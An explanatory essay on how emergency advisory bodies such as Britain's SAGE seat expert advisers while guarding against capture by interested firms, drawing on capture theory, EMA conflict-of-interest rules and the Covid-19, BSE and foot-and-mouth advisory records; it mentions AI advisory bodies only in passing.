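# How emergency bodies seat technical experts without handing judgment to interested firms, from SAGE to AI

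## How expert seats work and what capture means

In an emergency, governments convene small groups of officials and outside experts to advise on decisions or make them. Britain's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) is one such group, and governments have begun to set up similar ones for artificial intelligence. The people who best understand the emergency often work for the firm at the centre of it. Suppose the executives of a large bank tell the finance ministry on a Sunday afternoon that the bank cannot open on Monday. Ministers must decide before the Asian markets open whether to lend to it, nationalise it or let it fail. Their choice depends on what the bank's assets are worth, but the bank's own staff built the models used to value them, and no official can rebuild those models by midnight. So the ministry asks the bank's staff, whose jobs and shares depend on the answer.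 A government is in much the same position with the operator of a damaged reactor, or with the developer of an AI model whose behaviour nobody outside the company can explain.

### What an expert can do in the room

A seat on an emergency body can mean anything from giving ten minutes of evidence by telephone to having a vote. An expert may fill any of four roles. In a bank crisis, for example, a witness reports facts, such as how much cash the bank had at noon. An analyst interprets those facts, for instance by judging whether the bank is insolvent or only short of cash. An adviser sets out the options, and a member with a say helps choose among them.

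The chance that the expert's employer will get what it wants at the public's expense rises with each item on that list, mainly because the work gets harder to check. Auditors can compare the noon cash figure with the ledger a week later, and an executive who lied is in trouble. Honest specialists disagree about solvency, so a judgment slanted in the bank's favour looks like one more opinion. A slanted list of options is even harder to spot, because the slant comes from the options left out. The final choice means weighing taxpayers' losses against shareholders', and the bank's staff have a large stake in that choice and no special knowledge of how to make it.

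Agencies that deal with interested experts (people whose employer, clients or investments gain or lose by a decision) have written versions of this list into their rules. The International Agency for Research on Cancer, which convenes panels to judge whether substances cause cancer, admits some participants as "Invited Specialists". IARC (2019) stated in the participants' list for one panel that these specialists would not chair, draft text that interprets cancer data or take part in the evaluations. Observers have a smaller role; according to IARC, they speak only when the chair invites them and do not draft or evaluate.

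The European Medicines Agency (EMA), the European Union's drug regulator, bars current drug company employees from its scientific bodies under its *European Medicines Agency policy on the handling of competing interests* (2024), in force since May 2025. If the few people with the necessary knowledge all have disqualifying interests, the agency may still invite one as an "expert witness". The witness gives written or oral testimony but takes no part in discussion, deliberation or conclusions. When testifying in person, the witness attends only the part of the meeting at which the company is also present and able to put questions. The European Patients' Forum (2024) welcomed this role for such cases, but it had an interest of its own, since it was also asking the agency to be lenient with experts from patient groups that take industry money.

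Restrictions are tighter for roles closer to the decision. Someone who currently advises a company on one drug may not sit on an EMA scientific committee, but may join an advisory group when it discusses other diseases. If a company gives a grant to an expert's institution, the expert can serve as an ordinary committee member without restriction, but a chair in the same position must hand over the role when that company's products come up. The rules also apply to the agency's Emergency Task Force, so the separation of roles holds in a crisis, at least on paper.

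### Capture and its three routes

Capture happens when a public body's decisions come to serve the firms concerned rather than the public. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, say an industry has captured its regulator only if it has set out to turn regulation towards its own interests and has done so consistently or repeatedly. To meet this standard, anyone alleging capture must define the public interest in terms that others could show to be wrong, then show that policy moved away from it and that the industry's own efforts plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

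Writers on capture have long quoted an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president to leave the new Interstate Commerce Commission alone. Olney thought that the commission would increasingly take "the business and railroad view of things" as it aged. Carpenter and Moss consider the letter weak evidence of capture because it proves only that one interested observer expected it.

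Few emergency bodies leave enough of a record for anyone to apply such a test. A body may meet for a fortnight and make one large decision, and intent is hard to show when everybody in the room believed they were helping. The looser definition suits these bodies better, though it also makes capture easier to allege. Another of Carpenter and Moss's distinctions, between strong and weak capture, does apply to them. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the regulation were scrapped or replaced. Under weak capture, firms take some of the benefit but the public still gains on balance, as it can when a bank rescue is too generous to bankers but still better than no rescue.

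The most familiar route to capture is through money and careers. An adviser may hold shares in the firm, or an official may hope for a job there. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) cites a count of 148 former employees of US financial agencies who registered as lobbyists between 2009 and the middle of 2010. People can at least list interests of this kind on a form.

Officials can come to share the outlook of the firms they supervise without being bribed or blackmailed. The economist Willem Buiter named this cognitive regulatory capture in August 2008, in a critique of the US Federal Reserve's handling of the financial crisis that he presented at the central bankers' conference at Jackson Hole. He wrote that officials end up "internalising, as if by osmosis, the objectives, interests and perception of reality" of those firms. Part of his evidence was the Fed's interest-rate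 cut of three-quarters of a point at an unscheduled meeting in January 2008, which he thought only fear of a stock-market fall could explain. He acknowledged that falling share prices also warn of a weaker economy, so an entirely independent central bank might cut rates after a market fall too. The economist Alan Blinder, the paper's discussant, defended the Fed just as forthrightly, according to the Atlanta Fed's *Deep questions from Jackson Hole* (2008).

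Kwak, a law professor, later called the same problem cultural capture and proposed three channels through which the osmosis works.

One is identity, because officials more readily adopt the views of people they see as their own kind. Even arbitrary groupings have this effect. In a study of a Swiss army training course, officers trusted members of their own platoon more than members of other platoons, although the platoons had been assigned at random. Bank supervisors' ties to the industry were not arbitrary, since many of them had friends in it or expected to work there. Kwak describes a 2010 visit to a financial firm by staff who were setting up a new US consumer-protection agency. When an executive mistook an employee of the firm's existing regulator for one of the visitors and introduced himself, the employee replied, "No, I'm one of you."

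Status is another route to capture. Experimenters gave stars to some players after a trivia quiz, but in fact chose them more or less at random, and those players then received better offers in a bargaining game. In finance, that status came partly from academia. A regulator who could not follow the mathematics of a bank's risk model had to choose between an old rule everybody knew was crude and a new theory backed by famous economists.

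The remaining channel is relationships, because people dislike disappointing those they will meet again. Kwak quotes the blogger Steve Randy Waldman, who left a friendly briefing at the US Treasury in 2009 more sympathetic to his hosts and decided that he had been "corrupted, a little", although the only material benefit on offer was cookies. Firms also get far more of this contact than their critics do. Early in 2011 the head of the US derivatives regulator guessed that more than 90% of his agency's 475 meetings over the previous five months had been with large institutions or corporations.

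Results from a trivia quiz may not apply to a finance minister's decisions, and Kwak concedes that in most real cases nobody will be able to prove that culture, rather than argument or self-interest, decided the outcome. He still takes cultural influence seriously because rules about money would miss it completely. It may also be harder to undo than bribery, since a bribed official would accept a better offer from the other side, while an official who has absorbed a firm's view of the world does not know where the opinion came from.

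Information dependence, the last of the three routes, works even on officials who distrust the firm, because they cannot get the facts elsewhere or cannot test them. Buiter's example is a March 2008 scheme in which the Fed lent government securities to investment firms against riskier assets such as mortgage bonds. The Fed accepted the value that the borrower's own clearing bank put on those assets, less a standard discount. Buiter predicted that the borrower and the clearing bank would be tempted to overvalue poor assets. He was arguing from incentives and did not document any mispricing, but the Fed had no price of its own to compare with theirs.

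McCarty (2017), in *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry*, gets a similar result from a formal model. In the model, a legislature decides whether to let an agency regulate a firm. Only the firm knows much about what different policies would do, and the agency learns by watching how the firm regulates itself. As policy becomes more complex, outcomes move further towards what the firm prefers. This shift comes from the firm's greater knowledge, so even a witness's seat carries some risk, because someone who alone holds the facts can steer a decision by choosing which of them to report.

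### What an emergency changes

Kwak expects cultural capture to matter more when an issue is complex and the agency has little capacity to deal with it, because people then rely on cues such as whom they trust and who has the better degree. An emergency creates both conditions at once. Officials have hours instead of months, and the few people who understand the failing instrument or reactor have often spent their careers in the industry. Secrecy further limits whom officials can consult, because if word gets out that ministers are discussing a bank, depositors may start the run that the ministers fear. Academics, consumer groups and competitors are then left out, and nobody writes the analysis that would have contradicted the firm's.

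Jenkins (2021) describes something similar in *Making Good Financial Regulation*. In London in 2008, when he chaired both an investment firm and the fund managers' trade association, he watched bankers go into Downing Street to advise on a problem they had largely created, with almost nobody there to argue against them. Jenkins was hardly neutral, since he had his own industry to speak for. But he adds that officials consulted more widely over the following months, which suggests that the danger was mostly in the first days.

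Excluding interested experts also does harm, and in a fast crisis it may do more harm than including them. Without the bank's staff in the Sunday meeting, ministers would be guessing, and they might put public money into an insolvent bank or destroy one that only needed cash for a week. Independent experts can fill only part of the gap, because a professor of finance knows how valuation models work but not what this bank's traders put into theirs last month.

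Reiss (2014) argues that the word "capture" does harm because it condemns a close relationship between regulator and industry before anyone has looked at its benefits. She writes that industry usually has information nobody else has, and has more reason to share it with a friendly regulator. Tai (2019), in *Harnessing Industry Influence*, argues that firms pay to produce information because they hope to influence the rules with it, so a government that insulates itself from their influence should expect to receive less information. Similarly, in McCarty's model, a firm invests less in regulating itself when the agency's preferences differ from its own, because it fears the agency will exploit the investment. The EMA accepts much of this. Its policy treats interests and past work as part of what makes someone an expert, and reserves the term "competing interest" for interests that may affect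 impartiality or may reasonably appear to.

Much then depends on whether officials can get firms' knowledge without giving them a seat. The EMA's expert-witness rule assumes that they can. This is less certain in an emergency, when the facts change by the hour and a witness who has left the room cannot correct a later misunderstanding. But Reiss and Tai are writing about regulation in general, where a firm can often choose whether to volunteer what it knows. Bankers who need a loan by Monday will answer questions whatever their formal role, but executives who expect a prosecution have good reason to say as little as possible, and a friendlier arrangement might make them more candid.

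### Safeguards, and what to ask of a case

Governments have five usual ways of limiting the risk without losing the expert:

- A register of interests lists advisers' jobs, shares, grants and consultancies, either for officials only or, as at the EMA, for the public.
- Recusal means that the expert withdraws from a question in which he or she has an interest.
- Divestment means selling, or giving up control of, the holdings that create the interest.
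- Secondment terms set the conditions on which someone works temporarily for government while keeping a job, or a right to return to one, at a firm.
- Rival analysis puts the same question to a second group that has no stake in the answer.

These safeguards address different problems, and how well they work is a matter for evidence. Registers, recusal and divestment deal with an expert's financial interests but not their outlook. Secondment terms and waiting periods can loosen career ties. The EMA, for example, limits former drug company employees' work on matters concerning their old employer for three years after they leave. Rival analysis comes closest to addressing the other two routes to capture, provided that the second group can see the data and decision-makers listen. In 2005 the economist Raghuram Rajan told the Fed's main policy conference that financial liberalisation was making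 the system less stable. A Fed vice chair and a former Treasury secretary criticised him strongly, and Kwak records that policy did not change. Kwak's suggestions include permanent "devil's advocates" inside agencies, who would force their colleagues to answer opposing arguments.

Applying this to an actual emergency means answering five questions. Who sat on the body, and in which of the four roles? What did they know that nobody else in government could find out in time? What did they stand to gain, including future jobs and reputation as well as shares? Who could check them, using the same data, before the decision and not just at the inquiry afterwards? Who decided? The formal answer to this last question is often misleading. If a minister receives only one worked-out option, drafted by the firm's staff, the minister's signature is little evidence of who made the choice.

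## SAGE during Covid-19

The British government assembles a new SAGE for each emergency from its own scientists, academics and sometimes industry experts. The group gives advice but takes no decisions. It worked on Covid-19 for far longer than on any other emergency. Hallett (2025), in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, a report from the public inquiry that she chairs, counts 105 meetings between January 2020 and February 2022 and more than 350 scientists who took part or contributed. Most of those the government has named worked for universities or public bodies, and few stood to make money from the advice. Company money therefore explains little of what went wrong, which makes SAGE a good case for studying the other problems that can arise when a government depends on outside experts.

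### How a question becomes advice

Under the *SAGE Guidance* (2024), published by the Government Office for Science and the Cabinet Office, only COBR can activate SAGE. COBR (Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms) is the committee in which ministers and senior officials run the response to a major emergency. If a danger is growing but nobody has called COBR yet, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser can hold a "precautionary" SAGE. Sir Patrick Vallance, who held that post from 2018 to 2023, called one for Covid-19 on 22 January 2020.

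SAGE first met during the swine flu pandemic of 2009. It later advised on the volcanic ash cloud of 2010, the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011 and the Salisbury nerve agent attack of 2018. *Scientific Advisory Group on Emergencies (SAGE)*, a guide from the think tank the Institute for Government, counts at least ten activations before Covid-19. These emergencies were short, and Hallett found that SAGE had not been designed for one as long or as broad as Covid-19.

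The chief scientific adviser usually chairs SAGE, and in a health emergency the Chief Medical Officer may co-chair. Vallance chaired every Covid-19 meeting, with Sir Christopher Whitty, the Chief Medical Officer for England, as co-chair. The chief scientific adviser also appoints the experts, with help from a secretariat of civil servants. According to the guidance, they should choose the most suitable people rather than the easiest to reach, cover a wide range of specialities, avoid relying too heavily on particular individuals, and draw on existing networks, including industry experts. The guidance's list of principles for choosing experts includes no test of financial interests.

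People attend SAGE either as participants, who debate the science, or as observers, who represent government departments and may only ask questions or clarify a point. Participants mostly work as analysts, but they can also act as advisers, since SAGE may write papers that set out options with their pros and cons.

Sub-groups do much of the detailed work. During Covid-19 the most prominent were SPI-M-O, a modelling group that estimated how the epidemic would develop, and SPI-B, a behavioural science group. A question about closing schools, for example, would come from the Cabinet Office, and SAGE's secretariat would pass it to SPI-M-O. Teams from Imperial College London, the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine and other universities would run their own models, then compare and debate the results at a SPI-M-O meeting. SAGE would discuss the statement they agreed on, perhaps alongside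 SPI-B's view of how parents would react. The secretariat would then draft minutes, and the co-chairs would approve them before they went round government.

The minutes took the form of a consensus statement. Dame Deirdre Hine had recommended this in 2010, after reviewing the response to swine flu, so that ministers would get one rounded account of the science. Whitty says the statement gives a central view and, where necessary, the range of opinion around it. Graham Medley, who co-chaired the modelling group, estimated that reaching consensus added two days at most. Whitty and Patrick Vallance, SAGE's co-chairs, chose its first experts, approved the record of what they agreed and explained it to the prime minister in person.

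### Who was in the room in early 2020

Vallance and Whitty drew up the first list of invitees with the secretariat. They wanted people in the fields most relevant to the immediate questions, including some who had modelled earlier epidemics such as Ebola. Most of the outside experts came from medicine, epidemiology, virology and behavioural science. Scientists from Public Health England and the health department also took part, as did the chief scientific advisers of other departments.

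The government needed academics partly because it had let its own capacity shrink. Public Health England, the agency responsible for controlling outbreaks, had a budget of £287 million in 2019/20. Vallance told the inquiry that years of cuts to the agency's science budget, and the outsourcing of research to universities, had left it with limited scientific and operational capacity. Ministers therefore depended on outside experts for epidemic models, much as a finance ministry depends on a failing bank to value the bank's assets. Unlike the bank, the universities had no ownership stake in what they were assessing, and several of them could answer the same question.

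For the first months of the pandemic, the public did not know who these experts were. The government's guidelines still advised publishing SAGE's minutes only after an emergency had ended. In April 2020 Vallance told the Commons science committee that keeping the membership private protected participants' security and shielded them from lobbying. The lobbying argument has some force, because a company must know who the members are before it can lobby them. But secrecy also meant that nobody outside government could check which disciplines were missing, or who had ties to which firms, when ministers ordered the first lockdown in March.

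The secrecy made the presence of political advisers more controversial. On 24 April 2020 the *Guardian* reported that SAGE meetings had been attended by Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief adviser, and Ben Warner, a data scientist who had worked with him on the campaign to leave the European Union. Downing Street replied that they were not members and had gone to understand the discussion, occasionally asking questions or offering help. Accounts differed on how much they said. Sir David King, a former chief scientific adviser, objected to their being there at all. Critics feared that scientists would hold back in front of Cummings or lean towards what he seemed to want.

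SAGE's own rules do not settle whether political advisers should attend its meetings. As the crisis grew, observers from Downing Street, the Treasury and other departments came to the meetings, and Hallett thought their attendance useful because they could report the substance of the debate to people who had not heard it. They could also have challenged the minutes if these misstated what the experts had said, though she was unsure whether they felt able to. The argument for letting officials listen also applies to political advisers, but the risk is greater with them because a scientist has much less to worry about in contradicting a junior official than in contradicting the prime minister's most senior adviser.

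In May 2020 the government began to publish SAGE's minutes, papers and the names of its experts. The *List of participants of SAGE and related sub-groups*, which officials updated until 2022, includes about 150 people who gave expert input at one or more SAGE meetings. Around 65 are listed under a university. Almost all the others come from government departments, public health agencies, the National Health Service, research funders or learned societies, and nobody is listed under a company. The list leaves out officials who regularly attended, so it would not have shown that Cummings or Warner was present.

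### What participants declared

SAGE required participants to declare personal or business interests relevant to the meetings they attended. The government first published these declarations in December 2020, almost eleven months after the first meeting. The March 2022 version of the *SAGE COVID-19 register of participants’ interests* has 149 entries. By a count of those entries, 44 people declared nothing and 17 named at least one company that makes drugs, vaccines or diagnostic tests for people. The other 88 listed mainly public appointments, charity posts and research grants, along with a few businesses in other fields.

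The 17 entries cover very different ties. Some participants had advised drug companies or taken research money from them. Sir Peter Horby, who helped run a large trial of Covid-19 treatments at Oxford, named companies that had supplied free drugs for trials. John Edmunds, a modeller, declared that his partner had worked for the drug company GSK until May 2020. At least five people declared shares, stock options or a founder's role in a company. One was Vallance, who declared GSK shares that he had to hold until March 2021.

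A participant's listed employer did not always reveal these ties. The list of participants places the virologist Paul Kellam at Imperial College London, but he was also a vice president at Kymab, a biotechnology company that the drug maker Sanofi bought in 2021. His register entry gives both posts. The modelling group, SPI-M-O, included company employees. One was "contributing in personal capacity" while still paid by GSK, and two from the data firm Faculty took part on behalf of the health service's technology unit. The European Medicines Agency would have barred company staff like these from its scientific committees, though those committees judge companies' products and SPI-M-O was modelling an epidemic.

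Participants also seem to have differed on which interests were relevant. Neil Ferguson, an Imperial modeller, declared free computing time given to his centre by Microsoft and Amazon. Demis Hassabis, chief executive of the Google-owned AI company DeepMind, took part "in a personal capacity as a data scientist" and declared nothing. Neither choice is obviously wrong, since the rule covered only interests relevant to the meetings a person attended, and Hassabis may have attended few. But a reader could not learn from either document that he ran an AI company.

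Somebody also appears to have swapped Chris Dye's and Sir Colin Humphreys's entries. The register lists Dye as a professor at Queen Mary University of London and a founder of an electronics company, and Humphreys's entry is "None". The participant list, however, places Dye at the Royal Society and Humphreys at Queen Mary. The error was still there two years into the pandemic.

Many entries in the register also lack dates, so it is often impossible to tell whether an adviser already had a tie in March 2020. Very few give amounts, and none records whether anyone withdrew from a discussion. A person who attended once counts the same as a co-chair. The figure of 17 is therefore a poor measure of how much influence people with company ties had on any particular piece of advice.

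SAGE's participants probably had little commercial reason to slant most of their advice. The group spent much of its time on the spread of the virus and on measures such as distancing and school closures. Other bodies advised on which vaccines to buy and who should get them first, questions in which drug companies had far more at stake. Hallett's list of SAGE's weaknesses includes recruitment, attendance, the commissioning and communication of advice, and support for participants, but not conflicts of interest.

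### Narrow networks and official questions

The case for SAGE rests partly on this low commercial stake and partly on the number of people able to contradict one another. When several teams model the same epidemic, none of them can steer the answer just by choosing which figures to report. Hallett concluded that SAGE had given ministers high-quality advice under intense pressure and did not need fundamental change. A submission published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), apparently from the Government Office for Science, argued that nobody had offered a convincing alternative and that many critics had misunderstood SAGE's role. If so, the office was defending a system it runs. Even so, most of the critics Hallett quotes wanted to improve SAGE rather than replace it.

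The main complaint was that SAGE drew on too narrow a circle. It had no systematic way of finding a varied group of experts in January 2020, and Vallance accepted that organisers tended to choose people they already knew. Leon Danon, a modeller at the University of Bristol, told the inquiry that researchers from Imperial and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine dominated the modelling group, SPI-M-O, which he thought made the advice less robust. The published membership supports the first part of his claim, as 33 of the 103 people named as SPI-M-O members in February 2022 belonged to one or both of those institutions. It is harder to establish whether a wider group would have given different advice, and Hallett says only that it might have helped to challenge orthodox thinking.

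She had already criticised groupthink in the inquiry's first report, on the UK's preparations for a pandemic. That report called it a "systemic flaw" and held experts, officials and ministers all partly responsible, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry groupthink and churn fuelled UK government's poor pandemic response*. People who had trained together, worked on the same earlier epidemics and respected one another's work were likely to find the same things obvious, without any company paying them to. Kwak described the same kinds of social tie between bank supervisors and bankers, but here they ran between scientists and the officials who chose them.

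Whitty argued that including every group with a claim to a seat would have made SAGE impossibly large and given its members less chance to challenge each other. Hallett accepted this danger but still wanted the Government Office for Science to keep a register of experts willing to serve, separate from the register of interests, and refresh it through open calls for applications. In its reply, the UK Government (2026) said that it already had such a list and that, during 2026, it would improve how it chose people. It described open calls only as a longer-term ambition, because assessing the applications would take resources and a very long list would be hard to use in a crisis.

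SAGE's remit also excluded some disciplines. Its guidance leaves economic advice to the Treasury, so SAGE did not weigh the harm that a lockdown would do to jobs against the infections it would prevent. This split makes sense, since epidemiologists have no special skill in valuing lost income. But from May 2020 the public could read the scientists' papers and could see much less of the economists' work, which made the scientific advice look like the whole basis for the decision.

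Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at the University of Edinburgh who sat on the modelling group, thought that SAGE put too much weight on agreement in its consensus statements. He argued that a single view gives ministers too few options and so pushes them towards one course of action. The minutes left out minority opinions, so readers who had not attended could easily think that everyone agreed. Whitty and Vallance tried to describe the range of views when they briefed ministers in person, but that helped only the people who heard them.

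Sir Jonathan Van-Tam, then a deputy chief medical officer, defended the practice. He said that if two advisers brought the prime minister several conflicting opinions, the prime minister would ask which to believe and end up relying on one person's judgment instead of a view that many experts had tested. Hallett largely sided with him, but she wanted future minutes to state how confident the group was and explain any uncertainty, which the 2020 minutes did only occasionally. Whitty agreed that the minutes should have done this from the beginning.

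She also suggested that advisers give ministers a menu of options. This would answer part of Woolhouse's objection, but it would also bring scientists closer to the decision, and a menu from a narrow group could repeat the group's blind spots in a more persuasive form.

Officials' questions also shaped the advice. Some were so vague that experts had to rewrite them before they could start, and others were too detailed for the evidence available. Departments also bypassed SAGE and went straight to its sub-groups, which overwhelmed the modelling group with requests to test very specific policies. Sub-groups could choose their own topics, and modellers often brought work nobody had asked for, but this did not fully solve the problem.

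Edmunds gave the clearest example of advisers guessing at the government's limits. He told the inquiry that SPI-M-O was slow to model lockdowns in detail, and spent less time on them in early March 2020 than it should have, because he was not sure ministers would ever accept something so radical. He did not describe anyone telling the modellers to avoid the subject. The group left a major option underexamined just before ministers turned to it. Hallett blames the lack of clearly stated objectives and "red lines". Declaring shares and consultancies would not have exposed this problem, because nobody involved was protecting a financial interest.

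More contact with officials helped somewhat. From December 2020 the head of the Covid-19 Taskforce, the Cabinet Office unit that coordinated the response, attended SAGE and SPI-M-O meetings, which gave the scientists a better idea of which policies the government might consider. Two modellers also joined the Taskforce on part-time secondment. But information still went mostly from the scientists to the government. Edmunds praised the co-chairs for not bringing back accounts of private government discussions, which might have led scientists to adjust their advice. Without such accounts, however, Lucy Yardley, co-chair of the behavioural group, was largely guessing which decisions its work had affected. Hallett recommends that lead officials give structured feedback on how ministers use advice. Whether this recreates the pressure to please ministers will depend on timing, because feedback after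 a decision can correct a misunderstanding with less risk than a hint beforehand.

SAGE's participants did this work alongside other jobs, usually unpaid. Catherine Noakes, an engineer who chaired the group on how the virus spread in different environments, recalled requests with "almost impossible timescales". The government later paid some universities to cover the teaching of the most heavily burdened academics. Yardley noted that only people who could free up substantial time from their jobs and homes could contribute much, so the workload limited who could play a large part. The government has promised to update its terms for participants by 2027 and produce guidance on when it might compensate universities and private companies for the time of staff who serve at length. For company staff, compensation raises a question of independence as well as fairness, because a firm that keeps paying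 an expert's full salary for months is in effect making a gift of that person's time. The government says any payment scheme must protect SAGE's independence.

### Rival advice

In May 2020 King set up Independent SAGE. Its scientists held public meetings online and made policy recommendations, whereas SAGE is supposed to leave policy to ministers. It offered the public a second view of much of the same evidence, and Hallett counts it among the most visible outside commentators. But it had no official commission or formal route to ministers, and it worked largely from published data. It could criticise the government's advisers but had little chance to challenge their papers before they were discussed. Its campaigning for particular policies also made it easier for opponents to dismiss it as a pressure group.

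The two groups overlapped. Kamlesh Khunti, a diabetes specialist at the University of Leicester, was a SAGE participant, and the register of interests also lists him as a member of Independent SAGE. His entry was one of the longer ones for industry ties, naming more than a dozen drug and health companies. "Independent" meant independent of government, so a member could still have commercial interests.

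Ministers could also seek out dissenters. On 20 September 2020 Boris Johnson, then prime minister, held a "challenge" meeting with Anders Tegnell, Sweden's state epidemiologist, and scientists who disagreed with the prevailing advice. Carl Heneghan of the University of Oxford, who attended, had been joining Cabinet Office discussions since April and remained in contact with Johnson's team until 1 November. These dissenters had direct access to the prime minister, which Independent SAGE lacked. Such meetings can expose weak points in the official advice, but a prime minister who chooses his own critics may pick those whose conclusions suit him, and a single meeting leaves no time to check the competing numbers.

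Scotland's government set up its own advisory group, which exchanged papers with SAGE and interpreted its advice for Scottish conditions. The group could raise subjects unprompted, and did so eight times. In 2020, though, Gregor Smith, Scotland's interim and later permanent Chief Medical Officer, attended only 8 of its 40 meetings. The group also often struggled to reach senior decision-makers directly, which limited its ability to act as a check.

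Northern Ireland had no equivalent of SAGE until 27 April 2020. The health department's chief scientific adviser, Ian Young, had been ill from mid-February to late March, and the group had to wait for his return. Hallett found that Young and the Chief Medical Officer, Michael McBride, had a great deal of control over what ministers across government heard, and that few if any others knew enough to challenge them. This was risky whether or not either man had a commercial interest, because ministers depended on very few people and did not ask to see the underlying papers.

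### Publication and the abuse of scientists

By the end of April 2021 the government had published 684 SAGE papers and minutes, according to the UK Government's *Government response to Science and Technology Committee report*. Outside researchers could now examine the advice during the emergency, as they could not in earlier crises. The government aimed to publish within a month of each meeting but did not always manage it. In a fast epidemic, a month's delay meant that critics could correct a mistake before the next big decision, but rarely before the one the paper was written for. The consensus statements also left out most disagreements, which made them hard for critics to find.

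Stuart Wainwright, who ran the Government Office for Science from 2019 to 2023, told the inquiry that publishing SAGE's advice and minutes, which named the advisers, had led to more abuse of the scientists, according to openDemocracy's *Publishing SAGE advice led to abuse of scientists, Covid inquiry told*. Some needed counselling and security advice. Wainwright was well placed to describe the abuse because his office arranged that support, but his evidence cannot show how much of it resulted from publication. Several participants also appeared regularly in the press and would have attracted hostility even if their minutes had stayed private.

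Ministers' own conduct probably contributed to the attacks on experts. In the autumn of 2020 modellers drafted worst-case scenarios, which estimate how bad things could realistically get without countermeasures, and the government used them in its public case for a second lockdown. When events turned out differently, newspapers and some politicians attacked the modellers as if the scenarios had been failed predictions. Ministers also often claimed to be "following the science". The inquiry concluded, in a summary reprinted in East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025), that this phrase and the secrecy around economic advice gave the false impression that SAGE alone was behind the decisions. It thought that impression might have fed the threats against experts.

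Abuse could also change who is willing to serve. Scientists with no stake in the outcome have little reason to put up with threats and unpaid weekend work, while people whose employer or reputation benefits from their taking part have more. This is a conjecture about future emergencies, and the inquiry did not establish that it happened during Covid-19, but it is a reason to count protection for advisers among the safeguards against capture. Hallett recommended that every participant have access to support services and to advice on personal and online security.

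The government named participants only with their permission, and those who refused included four members of the behavioural group. This protects participants but limits scrutiny, because outsiders cannot look up the interests of someone they cannot identify. Officials could still collect a declaration of interests from every member and exclude anyone with a serious conflict, but the public would have to trust that they had done so.

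Hallett wanted governments to publish technical advice and minutes at the earliest opportunity unless they had a good reason not to, such as personal safety or national security. The government made a more cautious promise to publish SAGE's papers as soon as practicable, leaving the government of the day to judge whether releasing particular advice might do harm. Under the 2024 guidance, the government may also convene a sub-group of security-cleared experts whose conclusions remain secret. In an emergency that involves national security, outsiders may therefore have no way to check the advisers until long after ministers have acted.

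## The chief scientific adviser, from BSE to Covid-19

Ministers mostly learn SAGE's views from its usual chair, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, a civil servant who has usually made a scientific reputation outside government. According to the Institute for Government's *Government chief scientific adviser*, Harold Wilson appointed the first, the zoologist Solly Zuckerman, in 1966. The adviser now reports to the cabinet secretary and the prime minister, attends COBR when ministers need scientific advice there, and often briefs the prime minister directly. Unlike the Chief Medical Officer's post, this one has no legal definition, so the adviser's influence depends heavily on personal standing and on whether the prime minister wants to listen.

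In an emergency the adviser picks the experts, sums up their view and takes it to ministers. This gives the prime minister one person to question and hold to account, and avoids a choice between experts who disagree. But doubt can be lost along the way. The adviser may not invite an expert with an awkward opinion. A disagreement that took up half a meeting may shrink to a clause in the summary, then be left out of a five-minute briefing with the prime minister. Sir John Beddington, who held the post from 2008 to 2013, described it as "a conduit for advice rather than a single opinion". That is the aim, but ministers who did not attend the meeting cannot easily tell whether they are hearing the group's view or the adviser's own.

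### BSE and the cost of reassurance

BSE, or mad cow disease, showed how easily a caveat can get lost. The outbreak began in Britain in 1986 and, according to the US National Academies, infected about 200,000 cattle and led to the destruction of 4.5 million. In 1988 ministers asked a working party under the Oxford zoologist Sir Richard Southwood to assess the disease, including any danger to people. The group reported in 1989 that a risk to human health was most unlikely, but warned that the consequences would be extremely serious if it was wrong. In May 1990 the Chief Medical Officer, Sir Donald Acheson, said British beef was safe for everyone to eat. In March 1996 the government told Parliament that BSE was the most likely explanation for ten cases of a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal human brain disease.

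The public inquiry chaired by Lord Phillips concluded in October 2000 that the government had not lied about BSE. Ministers and officials had believed the risk to people was remote, and had been preoccupied with preventing an alarmist reaction. The inquiry called their campaign of reassurance a mistake, because the public felt betrayed when the government's message changed in 1996. It also found that officials had repeatedly cited Southwood's report as if it settled the science, although the opinion in it was provisional.

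Many people suspected the agriculture ministry, which was responsible for both farmers and consumers, of protecting the beef industry. The Phillips inquiry found that the ministry had no policy of favouring producers at consumers' expense. That clears the ministry of deliberate capture but not necessarily of cognitive capture, since officials who deal with farmers every day may find a reassuring answer easier to believe. But the inquiry could explain most of what happened without cognitive capture, because people who sincerely thought beef was safe saw little reason to keep repeating that they might be wrong.

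The chief scientific adviser was not the main messenger on BSE, but Sir Robert (later Lord) May, who held the post in 1996, wrote the guidelines that followed. The government published them in March 1997, well before Phillips reported. They asked departments to identify sensitive issues early, draw on a wide range of experts and presume in favour of openness when explaining scientific advice, as the minister Ian Taylor told Parliament in a written answer (Hansard, 1997). In his June 2000 lecture, *Science Advice, Policy Making and Public Confidence*, May linked this approach to BSE, where ministers and their advisers had at first underestimated the risk to people. He thought that mistrust of official statements on food safety had since fed public worry about genetically modified crops. By then the government had created new committees to advise it on human genetics, food safety, and farming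 and the environment, and had appointed non-scientists to each.

Departments could ignore the guidelines without penalty. In 1998 May and the departments' chief scientists reviewed how officials were applying them, but the Royal Society's *Guidelines 2000* (2000) still reported signs that they had not spread as far as the Society wished. Later chief scientific advisers revised them several times. The fourth edition, *The Government Chief Scientific Adviser's Guidelines*, which Beddington issued in 2010, tells departments not to press experts for firm conclusions that the evidence cannot support. It also tells advisers to explain uncertainty to decision-makers in plain language, and to say if they had only hours to prepare.

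These instructions address the weak point in the BSE advice. Southwood's working party included a caveat, but officials who passed the advice on dropped it. A rule that only told experts to be candid would not have helped, because the people who summarised and repeated their advice also had to keep the caveat.

### Foot-and-mouth and the modellers

Foot-and-mouth disease, which is highly contagious among livestock but rarely affects people, reached British farms in early 2001. The epidemic led to the slaughter of about 4 million animals, by the National Academies' count. *Modeling disease spread* (Kahn, 2009) reports that the agriculture ministry was still recovering from BSE and unprepared for an outbreak on this scale. Its vets knew the standard method of finding infected animals, killing them and burying the carcasses within 24 hours, but they were doing it too slowly.

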